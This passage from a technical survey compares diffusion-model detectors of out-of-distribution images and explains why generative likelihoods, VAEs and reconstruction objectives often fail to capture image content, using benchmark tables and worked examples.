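Earlier detectors of this type used autoencoders, which compress an image into a short vector and rebuild it from that. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, explain why the length of the vector is hard to choose. If it is too short, even familiar images come out badly, and if it is too long, the network can copy anything. In a diffusion model, the noise limits how much information gets through, and its strength can vary without retraining. Their method, DDPM-OOD, has four steps:

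1. Make 100 noisy copies of the image, from almost clean to pure noise.
2. Restore each copy with a diffusion model trained on familiar images.
3. Compare each result with the original by squared error and by LPIPS, a distance between the features that AlexNet, an image classifier, computes from the two images.
4. Express each of the 200 distances as a number of standard deviations above the average for held-out familiar images, and take the mean.

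The AUROCs below include versions that use only one of the two distances.

| Training data | Outliers | Glow likelihood | Squared error | LPIPS | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.061 | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.523 | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.685 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.059 | 0.775 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | Upside-down faces | 0.579 | 0.865 | 0.876 | 0.933 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.875 | 0.996 |

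Turning a face upside down hardly changes its colours or smoothness, so the likelihood barely changes. The restoration error does change, so the diffusion model has learned something about how the parts of a face are arranged. But for separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN, squared error alone is worse than guessing. The good result there depends on features from AlexNet, a discriminative model.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, hide parts of the image instead of adding noise to all of it. Their method, LMD ("Lift, Map, Detect"), covers half the image with a checkerboard pattern and uses the diffusion model to fill in the gaps. It does this ten times, swapping the hidden and visible squares each time, and takes the median LPIPS distance from the original. The squares have to be small so that enough of the image remains to guide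 the restoration. With one large central mask, the AUROC for handwritten digits against Japanese characters fell from 0.984 to 0.479.

LMD's performance also depends heavily on how it compares images. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, its AUROC was 0.992 with LPIPS and 0.155 with squared error. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, LPIPS gave only 0.607, while features from SimCLRv2, a network pretrained without labels, gave 0.713. A Mahalanobis distance on pretrained features, without a diffusion model, reached 0.806.

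### The path from image to noise

DiffPath, the method of Heng and colleagues, uses the differential equation that links images to noise to follow an image towards noise in ten steps, without restoring it. At each step, the network's noise estimate gives the speed of the path, and the change in that estimate approximates the path's curvature. DiffPath summarises these measurements in six numbers and fits a density to the numbers for familiar training images. It rejects images whose numbers are unusual in either direction, because the theory predicts that two distributions will have different paths but not which will have the higher values.

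The diffusion model doesn't have to be trained on the familiar data. Over twelve tasks, DiffPath averaged an AUROC of 0.931 with a model trained on CelebA, 0.850 with one trained on ImageNet and 0.501 with an untrained network. Much of the difference between the two trained models comes from tasks involving faces. In distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CelebA, DiffPath scored 0.897 with the CelebA model and 0.502 with the ImageNet model.

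Heng and colleagues originally got a figure of 0.999 rather than 0.502. The ImageNet model takes images of 64 by 64 pixels, so they had to enlarge the CIFAR-10 photographs, which blurred them, but did not have to enlarge the faces. When they shrank the faces to 32 by 32 pixels and then enlarged both sets, the figure fell to 0.502. Near-perfect results on images of different original sizes therefore need checking.

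The method may not work for every related model. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.973 and 0.993 for two versions of DiffPath on one scientific task. But it argues that flow-matching models, which learn a direct flow from noise to data, can give unfamiliar inputs straight paths that look just like those of valid inputs.

### Why unfamiliar images can be easier to restore

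Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, plotted the average denoising error at each noise level. For a model trained on clothing, digits had lower error than clothing at low noise levels and higher error at higher levels. Faint noise is easy to identify against a plain background, whatever the object. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, house numbers had lower error than CIFAR-10 images at every noise level.

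Javid and colleagues explain this by splitting the difference in error into two parts. Let p be the distribution of familiar images and q that of unfamiliar ones. The ideal denoiser for p, written D_p, returns the average of all the familiar images that could have produced a given noisy image, weighted by their probability. D_q does the same for q. At any noise level, the error of D_p on unfamiliar images minus its error on familiar ones is

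[error of D_q on q − error of D_p on p] + average of ‖D_p − D_q‖² over noisy images from q

The bracket compares how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise when each has its own ideal denoiser, and it can be positive or negative. The last term is the error added by using the wrong denoiser, and it can't be negative. Unfamiliar images therefore have the lower error when they are easier to denoise by enough to outweigh this added error. The formula resembles the entropy identity for likelihoods, with difficulty of denoising in place of entropy.

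Suppose familiar inputs follow N(0, 1), unfamiliar ones N(0, 0.25), and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. D_p multiplies a noisy value by 0.5, and D_q multiplies it by 0.2.

- Each denoiser's error on its own data is 0.5 for p and 0.2 for q, a difference of −0.3.
- Noisy unfamiliar values have a variance of 1.25, so the mismatch is (0.5 − 0.2)² × 1.25, or about 0.11.
- The sum is about −0.19. D_p has an error of 0.31 on unfamiliar inputs and 0.50 on familiar ones.

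The EigenScore paper by Shoushtari and colleagues claims that a denoiser for familiar data has a larger expected error on OOD inputs than on familiar ones. Its derivation shows only that this denoiser does worse on OOD inputs than the ideal denoiser for those inputs would. The mismatch term is the gap between these two denoisers' errors, and it doesn't determine whether the first denoiser's error is larger on OOD inputs than on familiar ones.

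To measure both parts on real images, Javid and colleagues used a second denoiser trained on SVHN. With CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of the advantage that house numbers had from being easier to denoise. The mismatch could be much larger for an ideal denoiser than for these trained networks. If house numbers are impossible under the CIFAR-10 distribution, an ideal CIFAR-10 denoiser given a slightly noisy house number would return something like the nearest animal or vehicle. The small measured mismatch may therefore result from estimation error, since the trained network removes noise from images it should treat as impossible.

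### Two sheets and the space between them

A second example from Javid and colleagues shows how the ideal denoiser can fail on outliers that are no simpler than the familiar data. Familiar inputs lie on two parallel sheets, and unfamiliar ones lie on a third sheet halfway between them. All three have the same distribution along the sheet, so only the position across the sheets matters. Place the familiar sheets at −1 and 1 and the unfamiliar one at 0. If the noisy position is y and the noise has standard deviation σ, the ideal denoiser for familiar data predicts

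tanh(y/σ²)

With little noise, the denoiser predicts a position close to −1 or 1. With a lot of noise, the input could have come from either sheet, so the denoiser predicts a position near 0, where the outliers are.

The table also gives the spread, the variance of the familiar positions that could have produced the noisy input. All values are averages.

| σ | Error, familiar | Error, unfamiliar | Spread, familiar | Spread, unfamiliar |
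|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

At σ = 3 the error is ten times as large on familiar inputs as on unfamiliar ones. The spread is always larger for unfamiliar inputs, because their noisy versions more often fall near the middle, where both sheets are plausible. But the advantage almost vanishes when the noise is strong.

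EigenScore bases its score on this spread. For an image, the spread is a covariance matrix with 3,072 rows and columns. By a classical identity, this matrix equals σ² times the derivative of the ideal denoiser. To avoid computing the whole matrix, Shoushtari and colleagues nudge the noisy image, record how the restored image changes, and repeat this to find the directions with the largest response. The score adds up the largest eigenvalues over several noise levels, after standardising each level on the training images.

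The spread isn't a general solution either. In the example with N(0, 1) and N(0, 0.25), D_p multiplies every noisy value by the same number, so its derivative is constant and the spread is identical for all inputs. The error is also lower on average for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones at every noise level, so neither score works in this example.

### Adding the sensitivity of inner features

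DUO, the detector that Javid and colleagues propose, combines the restoration error with a measure of how strongly one of the network's inner layers reacts to small changes in its input. Let φ(x_t) be the layer's output for the noisy image x_t. For each of 32 random directions v, DUO computes

r = [φ(x_t + δv) − φ(x_t − δv)] / 2δ

with δ = 0.1. It collects the 32 responses into a matrix R and adds up the three largest eigenvalues of RRᵀ. A high total means that small changes in the image cause large changes in the layer. The final score is

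γ × (standardised error) + (1 − γ) × (standardised sensitivity)

DUO has to be tuned without examples of outliers. It uses the layer whose sensitivity best separates familiar images from rotated and flipped copies of them, and the three noise levels at which sensitivity varies least among familiar images. The weight γ also depends on the rotated and flipped copies, and ranges from 0.21 for CIFAR-10 to 0.51 for CelebA. The method therefore assumes that real outliers affect the network somewhat as these copies do.

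The two-sheets result concerns the derivative of the denoiser's output, so it only partly justifies looking at an inner layer. In trained networks, the output's sensitivity was about the same or lower for house numbers than for CIFAR photographs, while the best inner layers were clearly more sensitive to the house numbers. Javid and colleagues suggest that later layers can cancel useful responses, but their theory doesn't identify which layer to use.

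### A comparison over twelve pairs

Javid and colleagues compared detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, using each dataset in turn as the familiar data and the other three as outliers. They measured running time for one image on an A100 graphics processor.

| Score | Average AUROC | Network evaluations per image | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.584 | not given | not given |
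| LMD | 0.771 | 10,000 | 190.85 |
| DiffPath | 0.784 | 10 | 0.29 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.817 | 350 | 3.62 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | 7,000 | 9.48 |
| DUO | 0.897 | 197 | 0.28 |

Of DUO's 197 evaluations, 192 measure the sensitivity (32 directions, two nudges each, three noise levels) and five measure the error. Most of them can run at the same time, whereas DiffPath's ten steps must run in order, so the two methods take about the same time. LMD needs more than three minutes per image, which is too slow for most uses. DDPM-OOD in its original form takes 5,050 evaluations. Graham and colleagues consider it suitable for medical scans, where a delay of minutes may be acceptable, but less so for self-driving cars.

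Most of DUO's advantage comes from the sensitivity. Sensitivity alone averages 0.856, while error alone averages 0.704 and falls to 0.148 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. DUO's average had a standard deviation of only 0.005 across random seeds, so chance does not explain its lead over EigenScore.

The averages hide large differences between pairs:

| Training data | Outliers | DDPM-OOD | LMD | DiffPath | EigenScore | DUO |
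|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.821 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.601 | 0.554 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.462 | 0.569 | 0.475 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.595 | 0.887 | 0.427 | 0.544 |

No method does well on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. DUO scores highest, at 0.657, but its lead of 0.015 over EigenScore could easily be due to chance, with 500 test images from each dataset. The reverse pair is much easier for both methods, perhaps because a model trained on CIFAR-100's hundred classes has already learned to denoise most kinds of object in CIFAR-10.

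DUO's failure on CIFAR-100 against CelebA is more serious, because faces look quite different from most CIFAR-100 photographs. The restoration error alone reaches an AUROC of 0.697, but the sensitivity is at chance, with 0.501. DUO's weighting favours the sensitivity, so the combination scores only 0.544. When Javid and colleagues used a separate set of CelebA faces to choose the layer and noise levels, the AUROC rose to 0.769. The network therefore does contain useful information about faces, but they couldn't locate it using only the familiar images and their rotated copies. Li and colleagues found the same problem with classifiers, whose most useful feature directions depend on the outliers. DiffPath reached 0.887 on this pair because, in this comparison, it used a diffusion model trained on CelebA and so had already learned from faces.

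The ranking comes from the paper that proposed DUO, the winning method, and its second author is also the first author of EigenScore, the runner-up. Results for the older methods vary widely between papers. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, DDPM-OOD scored 0.979 in its original paper, 0.944 in the DUO paper and 0.390 when Heng and colleagues reran it. LMD scored 0.992 both in its original paper and in the tests by Heng and colleagues, but 0.821 in the DUO paper.

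The comparison also includes no classifier-based detector. Heng and colleagues partly make up for this by comparing DiffPath with such detectors on two near-OOD tasks. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as outliers, DiffPath had an average AUROC of 0.607, compared with 0.907 for the nearest-neighbour score and 0.887 for ViM. With TinyImageNet as the familiar data, DiffPath had the highest AUROC, 0.845, compared with 0.818 for the best classifier-based score. Heng and colleagues suggest that classifiers have an advantage on near-OOD tasks because training teaches them fine distinctions between classes, although this training requires labels.

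On the same two outlier sets for CIFAR-10, DUO scores 0.876 and 0.952. The average, 0.914, is about level with the nearest-neighbour score, but the test images and their preparation may differ. The TinyImageNet result also needs some caution, because TinyImageNet images are larger than CIFAR-10 ones and have to be shrunk, and traces of resizing could be making them easier to detect. In tests by Javid and colleagues, DiffPath scores 0.993 on TinyImageNet but only 0.554 on CIFAR-100.

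## Why can a model fit the data well and represent its content poorly?

Several of the better detectors built on generative models depend on features from a different network. DDPM-OOD and LMD work well on CIFAR-10 against SVHN only when they compare images using a classifier's features, and SPEM's similarity score did slightly better without its flow. This is probably because generative training can produce a good likelihood or an accurate reconstruction without learning features that describe what an image shows.

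### Where the bits go

The Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 averages 3.464 bits per dimension on test photographs, or about 10,600 bits per photograph. Specifying which of ten equally common classes a photograph belongs to takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which is 0.03% of the total.

For a model that already has the exact density of the images, learning the class Y of an image X would shorten the code by an average of only

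H(X) − H(X|Y) = I(X; Y) ≤ H(Y) = 3.3 bits

Here H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once we know the class, and I(X; Y) is the mutual information, the information that the image and the class share. Content also includes details such as pose and background, but even 100 yes-or-no answers about these would save at most 100 more bits, less than 1% of the total.

A cruder model can gain much more from being given the class, because the class may help it predict many pixels. Suppose every picture has 1,000 pixels and is either all black (night) or all white (day), with equal probability. A model that treats the pixels as independent needs 1,000 bits per picture, and giving it the class saves all of them. A model that has learned to copy the neighbouring pixel needs only one bit, for the first pixel, so the class can save only that bit. The copying rule saves the other 999 bits without representing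 whether the picture shows night or day.

In real photographs, a small improvement in pixel prediction can also raise the likelihood more than knowing the class does. The original Glow scores 0.11 bits per dimension better than the smaller version that Nalisnick and colleagues used. That is about 340 bits per photograph, a hundred times the information in the class label.

Much of the 10,600 bits is noise that no model could predict, so the class's share of what training can still improve is larger than 0.03%, but it is still small. CIFAR-10 has an entropy of at most about 3.00 BPD, so at least 1,400 of Glow's bits are avoidable, and the class's 3.3 bits are about 0.2% of that. The imbalance grows with resolution. At 3 BPD, a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels takes about 590,000 bits, while naming one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes about 10. A classifier's loss, by contrast, depends only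 on how well it predicts the class.

Representing the class can gain a model at most 3.3 bits on familiar images, but this does not limit how heavily the model could penalise unfamiliar ones. Zhang and colleagues' PixelCNN++, for example, learned to reject digits with little loss of fit to clothing. Ordinary training, however, does little to develop the features that such a penalty requires. The likelihood therefore responds more to surface statistics than to content. House numbers score 3,300 bits higher than photographs, a difference about a thousand times as large as the gain available from the class.

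### Good samples are no guarantee either

Convincing samples don't necessarily show that a model has learned about objects. Theis and colleagues show that likelihood and sample quality are largely independent in high dimensions. A model that stores its training images and adds imperceptible noise to them generates excellent pictures, but it gives held-out photographs very low likelihoods. Conversely, a mixture of 1% excellent model and 99% white noise generates mostly noise, but its log-likelihood per image is at most about 4.6 nats below the excellent model's, which is about twice the information in a CIFAR-10 label.

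That mixture can still classify well. Let p be the excellent model, q the noise model, and suppose that each comes with its own prediction of the label. For a given image, the mixture's prediction gives the excellent model's answer a weight of

α = 1 / [1 + 99 q(x)/p(x)]

For a real photograph, log p(x) exceeds log q(x) by thousands of bits, so α is almost exactly 1. The mixture therefore labels photographs as well as the excellent model does, although nearly everything it generates is static. So neither a model's likelihood nor its samples can replace a direct test of what it represents.

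### Why a decoder can ignore the code

A VAE seems better suited to learning content, because its encoder must summarise each image in a short hidden vector z, or code. But training can leave the code empty, a failure known as posterior collapse. To see why, average the negative ELBO over the data:

−ELBO = H(data) + KL(p_data ‖ p) + average of KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

Neither divergence can be negative, so the best possible value is H(data). Now suppose that the decoder is a strong autoregressive network that can reproduce the data distribution by itself, with p(x|z) = p_data(x) for every z:

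- The model's density p(x) then equals p_data(x), so the first divergence is zero.
- An image reveals nothing about z, so p(z|x) is just the prior p(z).
- The encoder can output p(z) for every image, which makes the second divergence zero.

The bound reaches its optimum with a code that contains no information about the input. Encoding the class does not improve the bound, because it adds 3.3 bits to the KL term and reduces the reconstruction term by at most 3.3 bits. In practice it usually makes the bound worse, because the encoder's simple distribution rarely matches p(z|x) exactly.

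Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016) draw a general rule from this argument in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* that the code carries only the information the decoder can't model without it. Earlier researchers had mostly blamed collapse on difficulties early in training, but better optimisation wouldn't remove it when it is the optimal solution.

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, describe the choice in terms of two quantities. The distortion D is the average of −log p(x|z), the cost of describing an image once the decoder has the code. The rate R is the average of KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), the cost of the code itself. The average ELBO is −(D + R), and the mutual information I between images and codes satisfies

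H − D ≤ I ≤ R

where H is the entropy of the data. It follows that D + R can't be less than H. But a sufficiently flexible model can reach that minimum with R = 0 and D = H, where the decoder does all the work, with R = H and D = 0, where the code stores the whole image, or anywhere in between. The ELBO can't distinguish these solutions.

Alemi and colleagues generated noisy data from a hidden variable with two values, with each observation carrying 0.5 nats of information about it. Ordinary VAE training matched the data distribution almost perfectly, but the rate was only 0.0002 nats, meaning the code carried almost no information about the data. Dozens of random starting points gave essentially the same result. When they trained the same model to minimise distortion at a target rate of 0.5 nats, it fitted the data equally well and its code recovered the two hidden groups.

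They also trained VAEs on black-and-white MNIST digits, minimising D + βR for different values of β. The table shows the results, in nats, for one design with a PixelCNN++ decoder.

| β | Rate | Distortion | Sum | What the code keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Nothing |
| 1.00 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | The digit's class and stroke width |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128.4 | Its individual style as well |
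| 0.10 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Nearly every pixel |

The first two models fit the data almost equally well, but the first reconstructed an 8 as a 3, while the second preserved the digit's class. Across 209 runs with twelve designs, a model with a rate of zero achieved the best ELBO, −80.2 nats.

### What the remedies for collapse do

Setting β below 1 reduces the penalty on information in the code. In the table, the code then holds more information, but the fit worsens by 48 nats or more, and much of the added information concerns handwriting style. Setting a target rate also controls how much information the code holds, but not which information. Alemi and colleagues say only that they hope the code will retain the most useful part.

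Chen, Kingma and colleagues control which information the code stores by limiting the decoder. Their decoder predicts each pixel from a small window of neighbours, which is enough for texture but not for the shape of an object, so long-range structure has to go through the code. The designer must decide in advance which information is unimportant, and a decoder limited to coarse patterns would push fine detail into the code instead. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) keeps the strong decoder and adds a second reconstruction task, which makes the code worth using however strong the decoder is.

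Another common remedy starts training with little or no weight on the KL term and raises it gradually. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO!*, found that the code typically collapses again once the normal objective returns. They also show that a strong decoder isn't necessary for collapse. In a linear VAE whose decoder adds noise of fixed variance σ², the best code gives a direction of variance λ a squared weight of

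λ − σ² if λ is greater than σ², and 0 otherwise

With σ² = 0.25, directions with variances of 9, 1 and 0.04 get squared weights of 8.75, 0.75 and 0. The third drops out of the code even if it is the only one that distinguishes the classes. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to nonlinear networks, with an approximate rule that the whole code collapses when σ² exceeds the largest variance in any direction. Lucas and colleagues recommend learning σ² during training so the model can reduce the noise and recover weaker directions. The problem remains open, and *λ-VAE* (2026) criticises existing remedies for lacking a unified account of the cause.

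When the code is empty, the ELBO is the decoder's log-likelihood. A collapsed VAE with a PixelCNN++ decoder therefore has all the weaknesses of PixelCNN++ as a detector. Collapse also undermines the score that Havtorn and colleagues compute from several layers of hidden vectors. If the upper layers are empty, the score can reflect only the finer detail in the lower layers.

### Why keeping everything isn't enough

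This kind of collapse can't happen in a normalizing flow, because each z corresponds to exactly one image. But even an untrained flow preserves every detail of the image, because it is also invertible. Invertibility makes the class recoverable from z in principle, although a simple classifier may be unable to recover it.

Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, tried to make flows more selective. The information bottleneck is an objective that penalises information about the input and favours information about the label:

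I(X; Z) − β I(Y; Z)

With an invertible map, I(X; Z) is infinite for continuous inputs. Ardizzone and colleagues therefore add very faint noise to the image and measure how much information the noisy image's code contains about the noise-free version. In the limit of faint noise, minimising this quantity is equivalent to ordinary likelihood training. The second term, which requires labels, trains the model to separate classes. The weight β, here applied to the label term, balances generative fit against accuracy.

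Flows also have to model every dimension they keep. As Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) explain in *SRC-Flow*, redundant dimensions contribute to the likelihood along with informative ones. Suppose a flow turns each familiar image into 3,072 independent standard Gaussian values, one describing content and the rest detail. An unfamiliar image has ordinary detail but a content value of 5. That value alone would be enough to identify the image as unfamiliar, since only about one familiar image in 1.7 million has a content value so far from zero.

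The likelihood barely separates the unfamiliar images from the familiar ones, with an AUROC of only 0.59. The unusual content is almost impossible for a familiar image, but it lowers the log-density by an average of only 12 nats, while random variation in the detail has a standard deviation of about 39 nats. If the unfamiliar images also have slightly smoother detail, with a variance of 0.98 instead of 1, they gain about 31 nats. This outweighs the effect of the content, and the AUROC falls to 0.37.

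Jiang and colleagues found a related difficulty when they trained flows on features from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. Only 32 directions held 99% of the variance, but the flow had to model all the others too. Nearly doubling the width of the flow's network only improved FID, a distance between generated and real images (lower is better), from 3.58 to 3.54. Compressing the features to 32 channels first lowered FID to 1.65.

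Longer training doesn't necessarily improve the representation. In *Flowing Backwards*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a flow on compressed ImageNet images. Between 400,000 and one million steps, its FID improved from 13.82 to 13.05, but its classification accuracy fell from 46% to 40%.

### What reconstruction learns first

Autoencoders compress the image, so they must choose what to keep, but a squared-error loss makes them choose by pixel variance. A linear autoencoder with K numbers in its code keeps the K directions in which the images vary most, as principal component analysis does.

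Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested how useful those directions are for recognition. They ranked the directions in TinyImageNet by variance and made two filtered versions of the dataset. One kept the top directions, which explain 90% of the variance, and the other kept the bottom directions, which explain only 20%. (The two sets overlap.) They then trained and tested a small classifier, ResNet9, on each version:

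| Directions kept | Share of pixel variance | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 90% | 45% |
| Bottom | 20% | 55% |

The top directions give a blurred picture with the main areas of colour, while the bottom ones preserve edges and fine structure. The comparison shows that pixel variance is a poor guide to usefulness. It doesn't show that each bottom direction is more useful than each top one, because variance falls off quickly and the bottom set contains many more directions. The goals of fitting the data and representing its content agree much better on datasets without backgrounds, such as simple digits. They diverge with more classes, busier backgrounds and higher resolution.

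The model also learns the highest-variance directions first. In the simplest linear case, the unlearned fraction of a direction with variance λ is exp(−cλt) after t steps, where c depends on the step size. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, the model has learned only 4.5% of the second by the time it has learned 99% of the first. Balestriero and LeCun observed the same order in deep autoencoders. They suggest this is why features for recognition keep improving long after the reconstructions look good.

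Autoencoders with the same very low reconstruction error can still encode different features. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. One in each pair learned only to reconstruct the images, while the other also had to predict the class from its code. The two could have the same reconstruction error on both training and test images, but classification accuracy ranged from about 50% to almost 90%. An autoencoder with a large enough code can therefore support both reconstruction and classification, but training it only to reconstruct doesn't ensure that it will.

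### Why the kind of corruption matters

Training a network to restore damaged images can change which features it learns, depending on the damage. For linear networks, Balestriero and LeCun prove that adding Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction makes no difference to later classification. Reconstruction still favours the directions with the largest values of

λ² / (λ + σ²)

and this quantity always increases with λ. With σ² = 1, variances of 9 and 1 give 8.1 and 0.5, so the order stays the same. Diffusion models also train on Gaussian noise, but they are nonlinear, so the proof doesn't show that their features are equally poor.

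Hiding parts of the image can help, because the network has to use relationships between visible and hidden pixels. Balestriero and LeCun cite masked autoencoders, whose ImageNet accuracy rises from about 50% without masking to 74% with it. In their linear calculations, masking improved the match between reconstruction and classification on CIFAR-100. On a set of Arabic digits, where the match was already good, every mask larger than a single pixel made the match worse. The best mask therefore depends on the data and the task, and is hard to choose without labels.

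*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim et al., 2025) compares reconstruction with joint-embedding methods, which teach an encoder to give similar features to two altered copies of an image while keeping different images apart. In its linear analysis, both approaches need alterations that resemble the irrelevant variation in the data, and more data can't make up for poorly chosen ones. Supervised learning can overcome the same mismatch with enough data, because the labels indicate what matters. Joint embedding tolerates a worse match than reconstruction when the irrelevant variation is large, but reconstruction is safer when that variation is small. Consistent with the first prediction, joint-embedding methods held up better than masked autoencoders in experiments with severely corrupted images.

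A detector that sums squared pixel errors has the same bias towards variance. If the directions that distinguish two kinds of object account for 1% of the pixel variance, losing them completely adds an error equal to only that 1%, which a small difference in the background could easily hide. This fits the earlier DDPM-OOD result, where squared error did worse than guessing on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

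## How good are the representations of generative models now?

Much of the evidence that generative training neglects content comes from small models, linear theory or images of 32 by 32 pixels. Work from 2025 and 2026 on larger models has produced mixed results. It usually compares them with DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, image encoders that Meta trained without labels. Diffusion models trained only on ImageNet still fall well short of the best recognition encoders. The largest image and video generators equal or beat such encoders on motion, depth and matching the parts of objects, but they are weaker at describing what a picture contains.

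### Taking features from a diffusion model

A diffusion model outputs a denoised image or an estimate of the noise, so researchers take features from inside the network. Most current diffusion models are transformers. They cut an image (usually after a VAE has compressed it) into patches, represent each patch by a vector, and update these vectors in a stack of blocks. Extracting features takes four steps:

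1. Add noise of a chosen strength to the image.
2. Run the network once, with an empty class label or a generic caption so that the input doesn't reveal the answer.
3. Record the patch vectors after a chosen block.
4. Average them into one vector to classify the whole image, or keep them separate for tasks about its parts.

The quality of the representations depends heavily on the block and noise level. *Gen4U* (King, Mahendran and colleagues, 2026) studied Veo 3, Google's video generator. Linear probes worked best about 70% of the way through the network, with noise at about 60% of its range. Probes that can focus on particular regions worked best with less noise, about 30%, and a slightly later block, probably because weak noise preserves fine details, which are scattered over many patches and get lost in a plain average. Every probe did much worse on the last blocks, where the network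 returns to reconstructing pixels.

Researchers usually try many blocks and noise levels and report the best result. They often choose settings using the same validation images they report results on, as *Representation by Design in Generation* (2026) does for the probe's learning rate and stopping point. The resulting bias should be small with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, but it favours models with many settings to try.

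Besides linear probes, segmentation and correspondence are common tests. Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, and mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. Correspondence matches a point on one object, such as a cat's left ear, to the most similar patch on another cat. Its score, PCK, is the percentage of matches that land close enough to the right place, usually within 10% of the object's size.

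### Diffusion models trained on ImageNet

Ji, Martens and Lucey (2026), in *Should We Skip Diffusion?*, probed the decoupled diffusion transformer (DDT), which has one set of blocks for building features and another for denoising. They also built a version without skip connections in the feature-building blocks, so that each of these blocks has to transform its input instead of copying it forward. The table also includes a DINOv3 result from Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder*.

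| Frozen model | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DDT-L | 458 million | 59.6% |
| DDT-XL | 675 million | 61.8% |
| DDT-XL without skip connections | 675 million | 62.4% |
| DINOv3, small version | 29 million | 81.7% |

A gap of 19 points in favour of a far smaller network is strong evidence that the DDT models' representations are weak, but the training objective isn't the only difference. DINOv3 learned from a much larger collection of images, whereas the DDT models trained on ImageNet alone for 80 epochs. Shi and colleagues may also have used a small non-linear head. The resolution can also differ, since *CanViT* (2026) probes DINOv3 on 512 by 512 pixel images, while the DDT models work at 256 by 256. Masked autoencoders are a closer comparison because they also learn from ImageNet by restoring images. They reach 74%, which is still well ahead of the DDT models, though they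 typically train for longer.

The DDT models also received the class label as an input during training. This could have helped them organise images by class, or removed the need to infer the class from the image. The probe results can't show which effect was larger.

Better images don't guarantee better features. Three variants of DDT-L from Ji and colleagues illustrate this (lower FID means better images):

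| DDT-L variant | FID | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 20 feature blocks, 4 denoising blocks | 8.98 | 59.6% |
| 12 feature blocks, 12 denoising blocks | 8.82 | 51.0% |
| 20 and 4, with new initialisation and feature fusion | 10.90 | 60.4% |

The second variant generates slightly better images than the first, but its probe accuracy is almost nine points lower. The third has the best features and the worst images. Removing the skip connections improved both images and features, to an FID of 7.68 and a probe accuracy of 60.9%, so the two goals don't always conflict.

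Some of the weakness comes from what the network has to predict. If x is the clean image, ε the noise and t the share of clean image in the mixture, the network's input is

x_t = t x + (1 − t) ε

and it can learn to predict x, ε or the velocity x − ε. Any one of these, together with the input, gives the other two, so the choice looks like a matter of convenience. Liang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers*, argue that it changes what the network must remember. In clean patches of 16 by 16 pixels, only 8 of 768 directions hold 90% of the variance. For the velocity, the figure is 668, because noise varies equally in every direction. A network that predicts velocity must therefore carry the noise through all its blocks, which leaves less room for anything else.

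With these large patches, predicting the clean image gave an FID of 10.19 and predicting the velocity gave 139.83. Linear probes also recovered the class much more easily from the network that predicted the clean image. Liang and colleagues then tested the explanation by adding a single learned connection that lets the noisy input bypass the network. With this connection, velocity prediction reached an FID of 9.99. In this case, the problem came from the network's design and was avoidable with a generative objective.

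### Borrowing features from an encoder

Yu and colleagues introduced representation alignment (REPA), which adds a second term to the diffusion loss. This term rewards the generator when the patch vectors in one of its blocks resemble those that a pretrained encoder such as DINOv2 computes from the clean image. A more direct approach is to generate in the encoder's feature space and then convert the features back to pixels. SVG, a method by Shi and colleagues, does this with DINOv3. The generators in the table all have 675 million parameters.

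| Generator | Training epochs | Generation steps | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-XL, no borrowed features | 80 | 250 | 17.20 |
| SiT-XL, no borrowed features | 1,400 | 250 | 9.35 |
| With REPA | 80 | 250 | 7.90 |
| With REPA | 800 | 250 | 5.90 |
| SVG | 80 | 25 | 6.57 |
| SVG | 1,400 | 25 | 3.36 |

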